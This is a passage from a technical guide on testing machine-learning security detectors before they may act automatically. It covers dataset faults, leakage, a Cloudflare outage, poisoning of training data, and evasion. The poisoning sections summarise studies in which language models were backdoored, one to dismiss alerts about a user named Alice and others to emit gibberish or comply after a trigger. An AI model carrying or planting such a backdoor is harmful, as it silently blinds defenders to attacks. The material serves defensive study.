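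Simulated attacks often lack variety because it is easiest to run one tool with one set of options. Flood and colleagues found that all the denial-of-service attacks in the CICIDS2017 dataset, which try to overwhelm a server with requests, targeted the same web page. As a result, about 97% of the replies were within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that never occurred in harmless traffic. The researchers used this finding to re-examine LUCID, a neural network that detects such attacks from 100 values per flow, and matched its 99.7% accuracy with a random forest that used three values (two measures of size and the flow's duration). LUCID may do better on more varied traffic, but its score on this dataset is not evidence of that, or that either model would recognise an attack on a different page.

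Some datasets label attacks that are missing from the traffic. The largest attack class in CICIDS2017, with about 230,000 flows, came from a tool meant to keep connections open to exhaust the server. According to Engelen and colleagues, the version used sent requests to close them, which made the attack ineffective. *NetSentry* (2022) describes a similar fault in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where two attack classes contain only packets that open or reset connections. The researchers had to record their own password-guessing traffic to replace one of these classes.

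The simplest test is to count events by attack type, department, device type, log source and month. The authority policy can then require human approval wherever the count is too low to measure an error rate reliably. A more direct test is to leave one department out of training and compare its false-positive rate with the rate elsewhere.

Detectors also have to check for the attacks that the logs record. In Canale's simulated company, the logs recorded bulk data theft, such as someone reading a whole database table, but none of the pipelines that kept false alarms to a workable number detected it, because no detector compared the volume with what was normal for that user, table and hour. Once Canale added such a comparison, the recommended pipeline found 29 of 39 cases without extra false alarms. Canale wrote the fix after seeing the misses, so this figure is probably optimistic. Comparisons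 that ignored the hour raised alerts on nightly backups.

### Duplicates and leakage

A team normally divides its data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which the team uses to measure what the model has learned. Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training, so the model can score well by memorizing answers.

Duplicate records are the simplest cause, and carelessness can create them. In *CNS2022 Code*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) tell users of the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset to delete a file with "Copy" in its name, because the file adds the previous day's traffic to the folder for 2 March.

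Software faults can produce them on a larger scale. A connection under TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, ends only when both sides have signalled that they are finished. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first signal, so the last few packets became a separate flow with the same label. Engelen and colleagues found that these leftover flows made up 25.9% of CICIDS2017. The random forest learned to tell them apart by details such as header length, which depended on the attack tool and not on the attack itself.

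Repairing the flows did not remove all the repetition. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) took a corrected release of CICIDS2017 and removed exact duplicates and identical flows with conflicting labels. This left only 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 in Engelen and colleagues' corrected version. The two studies may have started from slightly different releases, but their counts for denial-of-service and password guessing are almost the same.

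Port scans naturally produce identical flows, because an attacker who scans a machine sends nearly the same packet to one port after another. These duplicates become a problem when copies of the same flow end up in both the training and test sets. If three-quarters of the data are randomly assigned to training, a test flow with one other copy has a 75% chance of having that copy in the training set. With 19 other copies, about the average for these port scans, at least one is almost certain to be there.

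Leakage can happen without duplicates. If the data is split at random, a model may train on a phishing campaign's emails from Friday and be tested on its first emails, sent the Monday before. Researchers also leak information when they compute word frequencies or remove outliers using the whole dataset before splitting it. Arp and colleagues found such problems, at least in part, in 73% of the papers they reviewed.

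The danger for automated response is that a system passes a test it should have failed. Suppose leakage hid half the hypothetical company's false alarms, so that the true false-positive rate was 0.1% instead of the measured 0.05%. With a recall of 80%, precision would be 7.4%, and automatically isolating laptops would cost $20,000 a day more than sending the alerts to review.

A team can find exact copies by fingerprinting every record and looking for matches between the training and test data. It should also repeat the evaluation, training on older data and testing on newer data, and keeping all records from one incident on the same side of the split. If the score is much lower than with a random split, leakage is a likely cause, although drift can have the same effect. To prevent leakage, Arp and colleagues advise setting the test data aside at collection and leaving them untouched until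 the final evaluation.

### Features that identify the source

Harmless and malicious examples often come from different sources, so a model can learn to tell them apart by traces of where they came from and learn little about attacks.

Arp and colleagues showed this with AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps. About 80% of the apps come from Google's store, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese stores. A researcher who collects examples without checking their origin will therefore tend to get harmless apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese stores.

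The researchers trained two detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. They then swapped the malicious apps for 1,000 from Google's store. Recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6% for one detector and from 88.3% to 73.4% for the other, while accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. Containing the address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app.

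Canale ran a similar test on 184,103 Windows program files. Here the origin was a toolchain, the set of programs that turns source code into an executable file. Each toolchain leaves characteristic patterns in the files it builds. Canale split the malware by when it was first seen and the harmless software by package, so that no package had files on both sides of the split. One detector, MalConv, was a neural network that read a file's raw bytes. Another used decision trees on structural features, such as header values.

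When the harmless test files came from familiar toolchains, MalConv caught 99.92% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.999993. But scoring files only by how often each byte value occurred gave an AUC of 0.990, which suggests that the task was too easy.

Canale then held out the harmless files from one toolchain, Microsoft's C++ compiler, so that they appeared only in the test. MalConv's AUC fell to a still respectable 0.958, but its detection rate fell to zero at a false-positive rate of 1% and at every lower rate Canale tried. MalConv gave 18% of the unfamiliar harmless files a score above 0.999. To flag no more than 1% of harmless files, the threshold has to exceed nearly all of those scores, and no malware scored that high. The AUC doesn't reveal this failure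 because it averages over the whole range of scores, including those too low for a response system to act on.

A later version of MalConv that reads whole files did no better, with an AUC of 0.947, so missing the ends of long files does not explain MalConv's result. The model trained on structural features kept an AUC of 0.9996 and a detection rate of 99.2%.

At a threshold of 0.5, MalConv flagged 0.09% of harmless files from familiar toolchains and 29.9% from the unfamiliar one. In Canale's design, a flag only sends the file to an isolated environment for testing. If the software quarantined flagged files instead, a company that installed a large package built with the new compiler could lose almost a third of the package's programs at once.

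Structural features do not always help. On macOS, the AUC of Canale's model based on file headers fell from 0.999 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. The model had relied on malware being in a "universal" format, which holds code for more than one type of processor, and it failed when new malware did not use that format. Canale recommends running a structural model alongside one that reads raw bytes and tracking how often scores cross the alert threshold, since false alarms can multiply while the AUC stays high.

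The most useful test for this fault is the toolchain experiment, in which the team holds out one whole source at a time, such as a software supplier, an office or a brand of firewall, and measures false alarms on it. A quicker check is to train a model only on fields that should carry no information about attacks. Canale did this for the simulated company's logs, and a model trained only on identifiers had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. A model trained only on the format of the records reached 0.61, and one trained only on their timing reached 0.63. Canale calls this little leakage, but a model trained on the content of the events reached only 0.72.

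Individual features deserve the same suspicion. Flood and colleagues separated attacks from harmless traffic in UNSW-NB15, another popular dataset, with 98% accuracy using only the protocol and the time-to-live, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. Both features reflected how the dataset's makers had set up the test network.

### Public datasets in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have repaired the best-known datasets, but the old versions remain in circulation. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reported further errors in CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, ranging from how the attacks were carried out to how the data was documented. They rebuilt the data and published the rules that assign the labels, which nobody had done before. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) also lists duplicated and miscalculated features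 in CICIDS2017. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) describes the several repaired versions available by 2025.

Not every paper reflects these warnings. *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025) calls CSE-CIC-IDS2018 a realistic benchmark, and its list of recent attacks includes both classes that *NetSentry* found to be faulty. By contrast, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) tells researchers to read Arp and colleagues' list of pitfalls before they design an experiment.

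A buyer should ask which version of a dataset the vendor used to measure accuracy, and how the vendor removed duplicates and divided the data. The dataset's name doesn't show which examples the vendor used. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared papers that reported how many examples of each class they had taken from CICIDS2017, and no two gave the same counts. Even a clean public dataset cannot show how a detector will perform on the buyer's own network, so the buyer has to repeat the tests there.

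### Missing and broken live inputs

A deployed detector uses other data besides event logs. It may need the company's device inventory to link a laptop to the accounts clerk, or a staff list to check whether she is on leave. These tables go out of date, and feeds stop when a password expires or a supplier changes a format. Often nobody notices that a feed has stopped, because missing logs look much like a quiet network.

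Canale measured the effect by removing inputs from the simulation. Without the device inventory, the system treated a person's laptop and account as unrelated and split the evidence between them. False positives rose by 64%. If the hypothetical company's detector had the same increase, its 100 daily false alarms would become 164. With no change to the model, precision would drop from 13.8% to 8.9%, just below the threshold for isolating laptops.

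Missing inputs also hide attacks. When Canale removed the records of what programs do while they run, recall fell from 72% to 28%. Removing the monitoring data made no measurable difference, even though it made up about 14% of all events, so the volume of a feed is a poor guide to its importance.

A team can run the same test by replaying recorded events with one feed removed at a time. If removing a feed lowers precision below an action's threshold, the authority policy should suspend that action whenever that feed is missing. Once the system is running, the team needs alarms for feeds that stop sending data, fields that are suddenly empty, and a drop in the share of events that match an inventory entry.

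### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

An input can also be wrong even when it arrives on time. This happened on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects the traffic of many websites. The company published an account the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

One of Cloudflare's products gives every web request a bot score, a model's estimate of whether a person or a program sent the request. Customers can block requests based on the score. The model depends on a feature file, which lists the traits it should use. Cloudflare refreshes the file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network to react quickly to new bots.

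At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. The query that generates the file listed the columns of a table without specifying a database. Until then it had returned columns from only one database, but the new permissions also gave it access to the underlying tables in a second, so its results contained many duplicates. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200, but the faulty file exceeded that limit.

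The first errors appeared before 11:30. The proxy, the program that passes requests between visitors and websites, had two versions. The newer one could not handle an oversized file, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages.

The cause was hard to identify because engineers were updating the database in stages. Every five minutes the query produced a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database ran it, so the network kept recovering and failing. Staff suspected an attack, especially when the company's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence. They stopped new files at 14:24, and traffic was largely normal by 14:30.

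The older proxy kept running but failed to calculate bot scores. It gave every request a score of zero, which blocking rules treated as the sign of a bot. Customers with such rules would have turned away large numbers of real visitors, while customers who did not use the scores saw no effect. This failure is more instructive for automated response than a crash because the system produced no error page and the rules worked as written, but they acted on a zero that meant only that no score had been calculated.

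Simple checks on the file would have protected both proxies. Before publishing it, Cloudflare could have verified that no feature appeared twice and that the number of features was below 200 and close to the number in the previous file. The software also needed to handle a bad file safely. According to *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's repair plan from that December, the program reading the file should have fallen back on validated default settings, and the proxy should have let traffic through when the bot model failed.

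In 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished this work. The bot product now rejects a file it cannot read and keeps using the previous one. If there is no previous file, it lets traffic through. Most configuration changes also spread gradually and are reversed automatically if errors rise. Gradual release matters most for faults that nobody thought to check for.

Two further precautions follow from the older proxy's behaviour. A missing score should have its own value, so that no rule treats it as a low or high score. The software should also stop acting when the pattern of scores changes abruptly, such as when every request starts scoring zero.

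A SOC has to decide what its system does when it has no valid input. For locking accounts or isolating machines, the safest default is usually to take no automatic action and page an analyst. The system can use the last good copy of a file for a short time, but that copy needs an expiry date. An hour-old feature file is probably good enough for a bot-detection model, but a month-old device inventory will still list laptops under people who have left.

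### Tests to pass before a model may act

A team can make passing these tests a condition in the authority policy. A model that fails a test can still rank alerts for analysts, but it should not trigger actions that depend on the faulty data. The team should set its limits before seeing the results, and repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model or changes a data source. The checks on live inputs and scores have to run continuously.

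| What to check | Test | Condition for automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the data | A colleague rebuilds the dataset from the raw logs and the written labelling rules | The counts in each class match |
| Labels | Two analysts relabel samples of attacks, ordinary harmless events and high-scoring harmless events | Precision stays above the action's threshold after correction |
| Coverage | The team counts events by attack type, department, device type, log source and month | The software acts alone only where the counts support a measured error rate |
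| Duplicates | A program compares fingerprints of all training and test records | No record appears on both sides |
| Leakage | The team trains on older data and tests on newer data, with each incident on one side | Precision passes the threshold on this split |
| Source features | The team trains a model on identifiers alone, then holds out one whole source at a time | The identifier model does no better than chance, and false alarms on each held-out source stay within the limit |
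| Missing feeds | The team replays events with one feed removed at a time | The policy suspends every action that falls below its threshold without that feed |
| Live files and tables | A program checks format, age, duplicates and number of entries before each update | The system rejects a bad update, keeps the last good version for a limited time and pages a person |
| Scores | A monitor compares the current pattern of scores with the usual one | A missing score triggers no action, and an abrupt change stops automatic action |

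## Guarding against poisoned training data and models

Poisoning means corrupting training data or a supplied model so that the resulting model has a fault the attacker wants. Poisoned data can pass every test for accidental faults. The attacker may not need to break into the company, because its defence is built partly from files, verdicts and models that outsiders can influence.

### Routes into what a defence learns

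Malware detectors often learn from shared samples and labels. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, accepts files from ordinary users, and some dataset builders use the engines' verdicts as labels. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that a small change to a file can reverse those verdicts while barely altering the features that a trained detector uses. A detector trained on the altered files then misjudges the originals. An attacker can make malware pass as harmless or make a legitimate program look like malware. In the second case, automated response might quarantine the program on every machine that has it.

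The researchers tested the attack with 13 antivirus engines, eight detectors and 60 target files. On average, the poisoned detectors misjudged 92% of the targets, although the planted samples for each target made up only 0.06% of the training data. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. A trial on VirusTotal itself confirmed that an attacker could make harmless programs look malicious. Malware received far fewer malicious verdicts in the trial, which the researchers describe only as a potential risk.

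Attackers can also poison training data through closed alerts. If analysts' verdicts become training labels, an attacker can repeatedly trigger alerts that look like a harmless fault, wait for analysts to close them, and so train the system to close similar alerts. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system with this kind of feedback, tested on alerts from a large company's SOC. A language model rewrites an agent's triage instructions using analysts' latest verdicts, and the system accepts new instructions only if they escalate every alert in a sample that analysts had escalated. This check guards against missed attacks, but it treats an attack that analysts wrongly closed as harmless. For two of the four alert types, the sample of 100 alerts contained only eight or nine threats, so a few wrong closures could remove a whole pattern of attack from the check. Ndichu and colleagues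 conclude that SOCs still lack an auditable way to feed outcomes back into detectors without creating blind spots that attackers control.

A company may also download a model that someone else has fine-tuned (trained further for a narrower task such as triage). The publisher chose the training data and could have built in a fault, but the company may see only the finished model and its benchmark score.

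Some systems keep retraining while they defend a network. An intruder who controls a few machines can falsify the data those machines report, and the system then learns from events that never happened. False reports can also mislead a model that is no longer being trained, but a system that learns from them may keep making mistakes after the reports stop.

### Why overall accuracy misses a targeted fault

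*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) uses an established distinction between indiscriminate attacks, which make a model worse in general, and targeted attacks, which cause errors on particular cases. General degradation tends to be noticed because false alarms rise or the model misses attacks it used to catch. A targeted attack leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged, so the attacker can wait for the right moment to exploit the errors it causes.

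Suppose attacks on one account make up a share *s* of all attacks, and a model with recall *r* stops detecting them. Overall recall falls by *sr*, but accuracy falls by only *psr*, where *p* is the proportion of events that are attacks. At the hypothetical company, *p* is 0.01% and *r* is 80%. If the account receives 1% of the attacks, recall falls from 80% to 79.2%, and the model makes one extra error in every 1.25 million events, a change too small to notice in an accuracy figure. If the test set contains no attacks on that account, measured recall and accuracy don't change.

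### An experiment with a poisoned alert classifier

In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) built a small example of poisoning through a downloaded model. In their scenario, a team that protects critical infrastructure switches to a fine-tuned model because it scores better on a security benchmark. The team doesn't know that someone has trained the model to dismiss alerts about a user called Alice.

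The researchers used two language models with openly available weights, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion). They created 1,000 synthetic alerts about suspicious processes, 850 harmless and 150 malicious. Each consisted of a user's name, a line of text and a label. For the poisoned version, they added 100 malicious alerts about a user named Alice, all labelled harmless. They kept separate malicious alerts about her for testing. The models could answer only "harmless" or "malicious".

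| Training | Llama: overall accuracy | Llama: Alice's malicious alerts dismissed | Qwen: overall accuracy | Qwen: Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Clean alerts | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert about Alice. But the cleanly trained Llama model already dismissed 20% of these alerts, and the cleanly trained Qwen model 71%, so poisoning raised the dismissal rate by 80 percentage points for Llama and only 29 for Qwen.

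The overall accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. Karlsen and Eilertsen describe 82.7% as a 4.5-fold improvement on the models without fine-tuning, but a program that labelled every alert harmless would score about 85% on data with this mix. The poisoned models' 82.7% and the original Qwen's 17.3% also add up to 100%, which would happen if the original Qwen labelled every alert malicious and the poisoned models labelled every alert harmless. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how many attacks on other users the poisoned models caught, so their results cannot rule this out. If so, the models' failure on Alice's alerts was part of a general failure to detect attacks.

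The poisoning was also heavy, with mislabelled alerts making up 9% of the poisoned dataset and 40% of its malicious alerts. Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge that real logs are far more varied than their synthetic alerts. Their experiment is good evidence that a dangerous model can look like an improvement on a benchmark, but weak evidence of how easily an attacker could create a narrow blind spot in a working SOC.

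### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large training set dilutes a few bad examples. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. In the training data they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. Such a hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase that sets it off is the trigger.

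The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a SOC would do. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

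A security team should therefore count the examples that an outsider could have influenced, and not be reassured if they are a small percentage of the total. At its stricter setting, the hypothetical company's detector produces about 42,000 flags a year. An attacker who caused one false alarm every working day would account for about 250 of them, or 0.6%.

The threshold for a triage model could differ from 250 examples, because the number probably depends on the behaviour and the type of model, and Souly and colleagues studied only simple backdoors in language models. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern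 holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The results are also not evidence that so few examples could lower a detector's overall accuracy.

Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers must choose their samples before defenders inspect the data and the trained model. In its view, the main limit on attackers is their access to training data rather than the number of examples they can insert. A SOC that trains on closed alerts gives outsiders some of that access, and it can use the defender's advantage only if it has kept the data.

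### Poisoned reinforcement-learning defenders

Researchers studied poisoned response agents before SOCs began using language models. In 2018, Han and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents to protect a critical server in an emulated network of 32 machines. The agents could isolate and patch a machine, reconnect it, or move the server. Without interference, one agent kept 21 machines uncompromised and connected to the server, and another, trained with a different algorithm, kept 20.

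Reversing the sign of 5% of the rewards during training only delayed learning. False status reports did much more harm. At each step the attacker made one compromised machine appear clean and one clean machine appear compromised, to steer the agent away from its best action. The agents then saved an average of only 3.3 and 4.9 machines. The attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker could falsify reports for only a few machines.

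As a countermeasure, the researchers slightly increased any positive reward the agent earned for an action it had deliberately chosen. This offset some of the attacker's influence in preliminary tests. A year later, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* that the countermeasure did not work well in a network of 100 machines, even though the attacker now knew only part of the network.

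Their replacement, called inversion, tries to undo the false reports. At each training step, the defender searches all the machines for status changes that would make the agent's preferred action look most attractive, and adds the corrected record to the training data. With inversion, the attacker took the critical server in under 30% of runs on average, down from almost 100%. When there was no attack, the agent usually still learned the best actions. But the search made training much slower. The method also assumes that the attacker falsifies machine statuses, so it may not help against other kinds of tampering.

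Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) later studied hidden triggers in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. They altered 1% of an agent's training steps in CAGE-2, a simulated network-defence exercise. When the trigger appeared, the agent did nothing 93% of the time, compared with 31% when 0.5% of steps were altered. They also argue that an attacker can choose a trigger that evades defences meant to detect it. The attack requires editing the agent's training records, so a company can largely prevent it by training in an isolated simulator and freezing the agent before release.

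### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where each training example came from, who or what labelled it and when, and which versions of the model were trained on it. For a downloaded model, the record should include the publisher, the original model and the fine-tuning data. It should also include a cryptographic fingerprint so the team can confirm that the file it installs is the one it tested.

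Such records help a team limit its trust in data and repair damage, but they do not detect poisoning. In the attack by Yang and colleagues, the record would correctly show that antivirus engines had classified the altered malware as harmless. A team can require independent evidence before it accepts a label, such as the file's behaviour in an isolated environment. If a source later proves bad, the team can find every model trained on its data, remove the examples and retrain.

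Karlsen and Eilertsen recommend considering a model provider's reputation, but reputation does not show what a particular model learned. If a buyer cannot inspect the fine-tuning data, the authority policy should let the model rank alerts but not close them.

### Holding back recent feedback

A team can keep new verdicts out of training for, say, 30 days. During that time an investigation may show that an alert closed as harmless was part of an attack. The delay also gives analysts time to notice a sudden run of similar closures.

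Delaying the use of new verdicts in training makes a model adapt more slowly. Chen and colleagues retrain on the latest window because old verdicts can become wrong. For example, an alert about an address that once signalled a threat may be harmless after the company has blocked that address. One compromise for a triage model is to train on confirmed attacks at once and delay only the "harmless" verdicts, since training on these makes the model close more alerts. For a model that isolates machines, both kinds of verdict should be delayed, because an attacker may be trying to make legitimate activity look malicious.

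Delay does little against a patient attacker, so the team should also cap how many examples any one user, machine or outside source can contribute to a training round. The cap should be a fixed number, because a percentage would let in more poisoned examples as the dataset grew. With a limit of ten per user, only ten of the 100 mislabelled alerts about Alice would have entered the training data, though ten might still have been enough for the attack to work.

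REFINE adds random checks of alerts that the agent has closed. These help catch general errors but can easily miss a narrow fault. If analysts check 1% of closures and an intrusion produces five alerts, all wrongly closed, they have about a 5% chance of checking at least one. Sampling more heavily from alerts on administrators' accounts and critical servers would improve those odds where a missed intrusion would do the most harm.

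### Tests split by user and asset

Measuring recall separately for each user and machine can expose a fault that doesn't show up in the average. But with 20 malicious events a day across the whole company, most accounts have no real attacks to test on.

The team can test a model that reads alerts as text by taking known attacks and changing only the account name. Running 50 malicious alerts under each of 1,000 names takes 50,000 model calls, which is manageable for a small model on the company's own machines. If the verdict changes with the name, an analyst should find out why. There may be a good reason, since a tool that is suspicious on the accounts clerk's laptop may be normal for an administrator. This test would have shown whether Karlsen and Eilertsen's models dismissed attacks only on Alice or on everyone.

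This test finds only the triggers that someone thinks to try. An attacker could use a file name or an odd phrase instead of an account, and testing phrases close to the trigger may not reveal it. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, backdoored models usually behaved normally when a phrase resembled the trigger but did not match it.

### Comparison with a clean reference model

The team can also run a second model, trained on data it trusts, on the same alerts and group the disagreements by user and asset. The more accurate this reference model is, the fewer alerts the comparison needs. Suppose the model in use dismisses every malicious alert about Alice. A reference like the clean Llama, which dismissed 20% of them, has a 4% chance of also dismissing two in a row. With a reference like the clean Qwen, which dismissed 71%, it takes nine alerts to bring the chance of dismissing them all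 below 5%. These figures assume that the reference model's errors are independent.

The reference model cannot serve as a second check if it was trained on the same poisoned data. To get a clean reference for a downloaded model, the team would have to fine-tune the original model on its own trusted data, and the team might then prefer to use that version instead of the downloaded one.

Of these defences, running a reference model on live alerts has the best chance of catching an unknown trigger, because the attacker has to use the trigger to benefit from it. When the reference model classifies an alert as malicious, it only needs permission to stop the main model from closing that alert and to send it to an analyst. If the two models' disagreements cluster around one account or file name, the team should suspend automatic closing for all alerts of that type and use the provenance records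 to trace the training examples behind the disagreements.

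## Testing detectors against evasion, new attacks and change

A detector trained on sound data can still fail in service for three reasons. An attacker may alter an attack until the model classifies it as harmless, which is called evasion. An attack may be of a type the team did not consider when training and tuning the detector. The detector may also become outdated as ordinary activity and attacks change, which is called drift. The team should test for each problem separately, because a good result on one test is weak evidence of how the detector will perform on the others.

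Several detectors have done well on one test and badly on another. Canale appended random or harmless bytes to 1,000 malicious Windows files that MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes, had caught. At most 1% then escaped detection, but the same model failed on harmless files from an unfamiliar toolchain. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to adapt to drift. An attacker with full access to the model evaded it every time. In Canale's simulated company, a system that adds up weak signals about each person or machine coped well with a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, with false alarms rising only from 30 to 35 a day, but a tuned version lost three-quarters of its recall on new types of attack.

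In an evasion test, someone uses feedback from the detector to disguise a familiar attack. A held-out test uses an unfamiliar, undisguised attack. In a drift test, harmless events change as well, so the main problem may be false alarms.

### Changing the program or changing its numbers

A malware detector usually judges a list of numbers that describe a program, such as its size and the system functions it calls. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this as a function φ that turns a program *z* into features *x* = φ(*z*), which a classifier *g* then judges. To evade the detector, the attacker needs a sequence of changes *T* such that

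*g*(φ(*T*(*z*))) = harmless,

while the changed program still does its malicious work. The changes have to meet four conditions. The attacker must be able to make them automatically, and the new program must pass the same tests of behaviour as the old one. It must also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive routine processing such as the removal of unused code.

Many researchers take a shortcut and alter the features directly, looking for a small change δ that makes *g* classify *x* + δ as harmless. But there may be no working program with the features *x* + δ. For example, if one feature records whether a program encrypts files, setting it to zero could fool the model, but real ransomware has to encrypt files. Adding a call to a system function also requires valid parameters and supporting code, which alter other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these by-products side-effect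 features, η. The real program therefore has the features *x* + δ + η, which the detector may still flag.

They prove that an attack on the program can succeed only if an attack on the features exists, but an attack on the features doesn't guarantee one on the program. A successful attack on the features is therefore a warning that needs checking with a real program. Failing to find one is only mildly reassuring, because the search may have missed it.

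Network detectors raise the same problem. An intruder can pad his own packets or send them more slowly but cannot freely choose the size of a server's replies. Sending packets more slowly also changes the duration and rate of a connection. If a test edits these values independently, it describes traffic that could never occur. Pierazzi and colleagues list network intrusion detectors among the systems that researchers have attacked with real inputs, but success rates on malware files do not indicate how often attacks using network traffic would succeed.

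### How often evasion succeeds

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the taxonomy covers when in a model's life an attack takes place and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion, unlike poisoning, targets a finished model. An evasion rate means little unless the tester also states what the attacker knew and could change.

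Pierazzi and colleagues used full knowledge of DREBIN, a well-known Android malware classifier, and a hardened version of it to evade both. They copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones, which took minutes per app. Canale's attacker also had full access to the target model, MalConv, but could only append data to a file. The attacker chose bytes that exploited the model's calculations and got 2.6% of files past it with 1 KB of padding and 16.8% with 10 KB.

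Li and colleagues compared two attackers on AdvDA. The first had full access and used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the features in the direction that most increases the model's error, while keeping them within a fixed distance of their original values. This attack succeeded every time, but it changed only the feature values, not a real program. The second attacker used MalGuise, which changes the program itself by rerouting function calls through added code that doesn't affect what the program does. This attacker knew the type of features and could get the detector's score after each change, and succeeded 13% of the time.

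Knowing less about a detector does not always make an attacker less successful. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) assumed an attacker who saw only the detector's verdict, malicious or harmless. The attacker trained a reinforcement-learning agent against a substitute detector built from different data. The agent learned which pieces of harmless code to add and when to submit the result to the real target. It succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven Android detectors. Reusing its learned strategy on a new detector gave a relative gain of 82% over resubmitting apps that had fooled the substitute. For a buyer, this means that a vendor can keep its model secret and still face an attacker who has practised on another detector.

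Commercial products are vulnerable too. *DroidBreaker* (2026) describes an attack that made up to 300 changes per app and evaded one research detector for Android 70% of the time within ten queries. On VirusTotal, where the attacker could see how many antivirus engines flagged each version, ten queries reduced detections by an average of 29%. Two large vendors' mobile engines missed most of the modified apps.

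### Attack types outside the tuning

Sixteen of the 26 attack types in Canale's simulation existed when Canale tuned the detection rules and wrote exceptions for harmless activity that triggered them. The other ten came later, so they served as a held-out set.

The tuned rules' recall fell from 0.85 on the first sixteen types to 0.22 on the ten held-out ones. The recall of graph fusion, a more elaborate method, fell from 0.97 to 0.30. Fusion gives each person or machine a risk *r* between 0 and 1, and a signal of weight *w* raises it to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). Two signals of weight 0.5 therefore raise a risk of 0 to 0.75, above the alert level of 0.7. The graph version also passes 40% of a signal's weight to linked people and machines, so evidence from a laptop can count against its owner's account. But fusion can only combine signals that some detector has raised, and Canale concludes that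 it shares the weakness of the rules that supply them.

The two groups contain different attacks, so the later ten may also be inherently harder to catch. A better design would rotate the held-out type, tune the system without it each time, and compare recall on that type with and without tuning. Still, the drop is too large to ignore, and Canale's complete pipeline had a similar one, detecting 113 of 128 cases of familiar types and 14 of 81 cases of held-out types.

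The pipelines did worse when Canale ran them on real data: 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a red team (staff hired to act as intruders) had left known traces. With false alarms limited to ten a day, only one alert concerned the red team, and its evidence covered 19 of 169 cases. The pipelines had only one type of log and no tables linking people to machines, so this result reflects missing data as well as unfamiliar attacks.

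To hold out an attack type properly, the team has to keep it out of the training data, the written rules, the exceptions and the choice of threshold. It should also count independent attacks rather than files, because many files may be versions of the same attack. In Canale's tests on Linux malware, all 69 malicious files for LoongArch processors were near-identical builds of a single program.

### Drift and time-ordered tests

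Drift can change a detector's inputs, as when staff get new software, or the proportion of attacks among those inputs. It can also change what an event means. For example, a remote-control tool that once signalled an intruder becomes normal when the help desk adopts it.

Randomly splitting data into training and test sets hides drift as well as leakage. TESSERACT, a 2019 evaluation method, made time-ordered testing a standard for malware classifiers. The tester trains the classifier on data from an early period, fixes the threshold, and measures performance on each later period separately, with a realistic proportion of malware. McFadden and colleagues, who follow these rules, warn that ignoring them can substantially inflate results.

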